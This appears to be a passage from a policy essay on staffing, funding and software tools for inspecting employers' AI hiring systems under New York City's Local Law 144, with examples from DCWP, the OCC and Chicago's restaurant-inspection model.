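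DCWP sought technical expertise from the Office of Technology and Innovation, which advised it on the rules for Local Law 144 and agreed to help evaluate tools. The partnership worked while DCWP was writing the rules. Once enforcement began, DCWP did not consistently ask for help deciding whether a tool fell under the law, Washington Legal Foundation reports. An inspector has to know enough to recognize a difficult question before passing it on, and may be reluctant to wait weeks for another agency's answer. A regulator could require the two agencies to decide together in every case whether a tool is covered, but the second agency would need staff for that work.

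A specialist unit inside the regulator avoids some of this delay. New York's new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. An earlier DCWP analysis measured a drop in tips that an inspector watching one courier for a day could not have measured. In December 2023, on the day a minimum pay law for couriers took effect, Uber and DoorDash started asking for tips after checkout instead of before. Within a week, the average tip fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery, as Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Stolen $550M From Workers By Changing How Customers Tip* (2026) reports. The average tip was $2.17 on apps such as Grubhub that kept the option before checkout.

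Pay is an unusually good subject for such a unit because the apps record every payment and underpayment is easy to define, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant leaves no such trace. A small unit can't join every visit. Its members will spend months on a few large companies, as the Italian financial police who inspected Foodinho did, while ordinary inspectors handle the haulage firms and shops. Those inspectors still need enough training to export a log and notice when it looks odd.

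Outside experts can add labour cheaply. The Cornell students made at most about 620 half-hour searches, or 310 hours, which is about eight weeks of work for one official. DCWP later used the results to choose companies to review. But only 31% of the records the students flagged as possible bias audits were audits, so somebody had to check them all. The researchers also had no power to demand anything from an employer.

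A regulator can give hired experts some of that access by bringing them on a visit. Independent experts are hard to find, because many people who understand hiring software work for vendors or for the auditors that employers pay, and they might have to criticize a past or future client. Experts also leave when the job ends, so the regulator must pay again for the same knowledge unless its own staff learn from the visit.

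### Paying for visits, and letting software do some of the work

Fees could pay for more staff. The OCC gets nearly all of its income from fees on the banks it supervises, so its budget is steadier than that of an agency whose funding legislators vote on each year. Charging all supervised firms, rather than only those that break the rules, also pays for visits that find no violations.

If each of the 300,000 European firms that use AI paid €100 a year, and an inspector cost €100,000 a year, the fees would support 300 inspectors. Together, the inspectors could make 6,000 visits a year, enough to reach each firm once every 50 years. Visiting each firm every five years would raise the fee to €1,000 a year. Tilbrook could afford that, but it would be a burden for a shop with one camera system.

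The OCC's arrangement has two weaknesses. A US bank can switch from a national licence to a state one, which changes its supervisor and its fees, so the OCC has a reason to keep its banks content. The arrangement also works only because every bank needs a licence. An employer doesn't need one to buy hiring software, so a fee on declared AI use would reward firms that declare nothing. Charging vendors would be easier, since there are fewer of them and they know who their customers are, but they would probably pass on the cost.

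Regulators can also use software to choose where to inspect or to prepare for visits. In 2014 Chicago tested a statistical model that ranked restaurants by their risk of a critical food-safety violation. Over a two-month trial, following the model's order would have brought inspectors to restaurants with such violations about a week earlier on average. However, the model's predictors included which inspectors covered a restaurant. A restaurant could therefore rank high because its inspector was strict rather than because its kitchen was dirty, and restaurants with lenient inspectors could look safe.

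For Local Law 144, software could take over much of the searching. In 2024, Gerchick and colleagues used programs to extract tables from the audit reports but had to copy some by hand because every employer used a different layout. Current AI models read such documents much more easily. DCWP could use one to automatically check the careers pages of every large employer each month, save a copy of each audit, recalculate the impact ratios and list audits more than a year old. But this would still be desk review, so it would not find a tool that an employer had never disclosed.

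During a visit, an AI model could also read thousands of applications from an exported log, while an inspector has time for only 59. But the model's mistakes would then matter more. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rejections were wrong, and the model flagged 80% of those and 10% of the 9,500 correct ones. That would be 400 correct flags and 950 false ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. An inspector who accepted the flags without reading the applications would be doing what Tilbrook's manager does with the reds.

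The inspector should also read a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag, to find out what it misses. This is especially important if the vendor built its hiring tool on the same general-purpose model that the regulator uses. The hiring tool and the regulator's software might both misread the same foreign qualification, and the regulator's software would then confirm the rejection.
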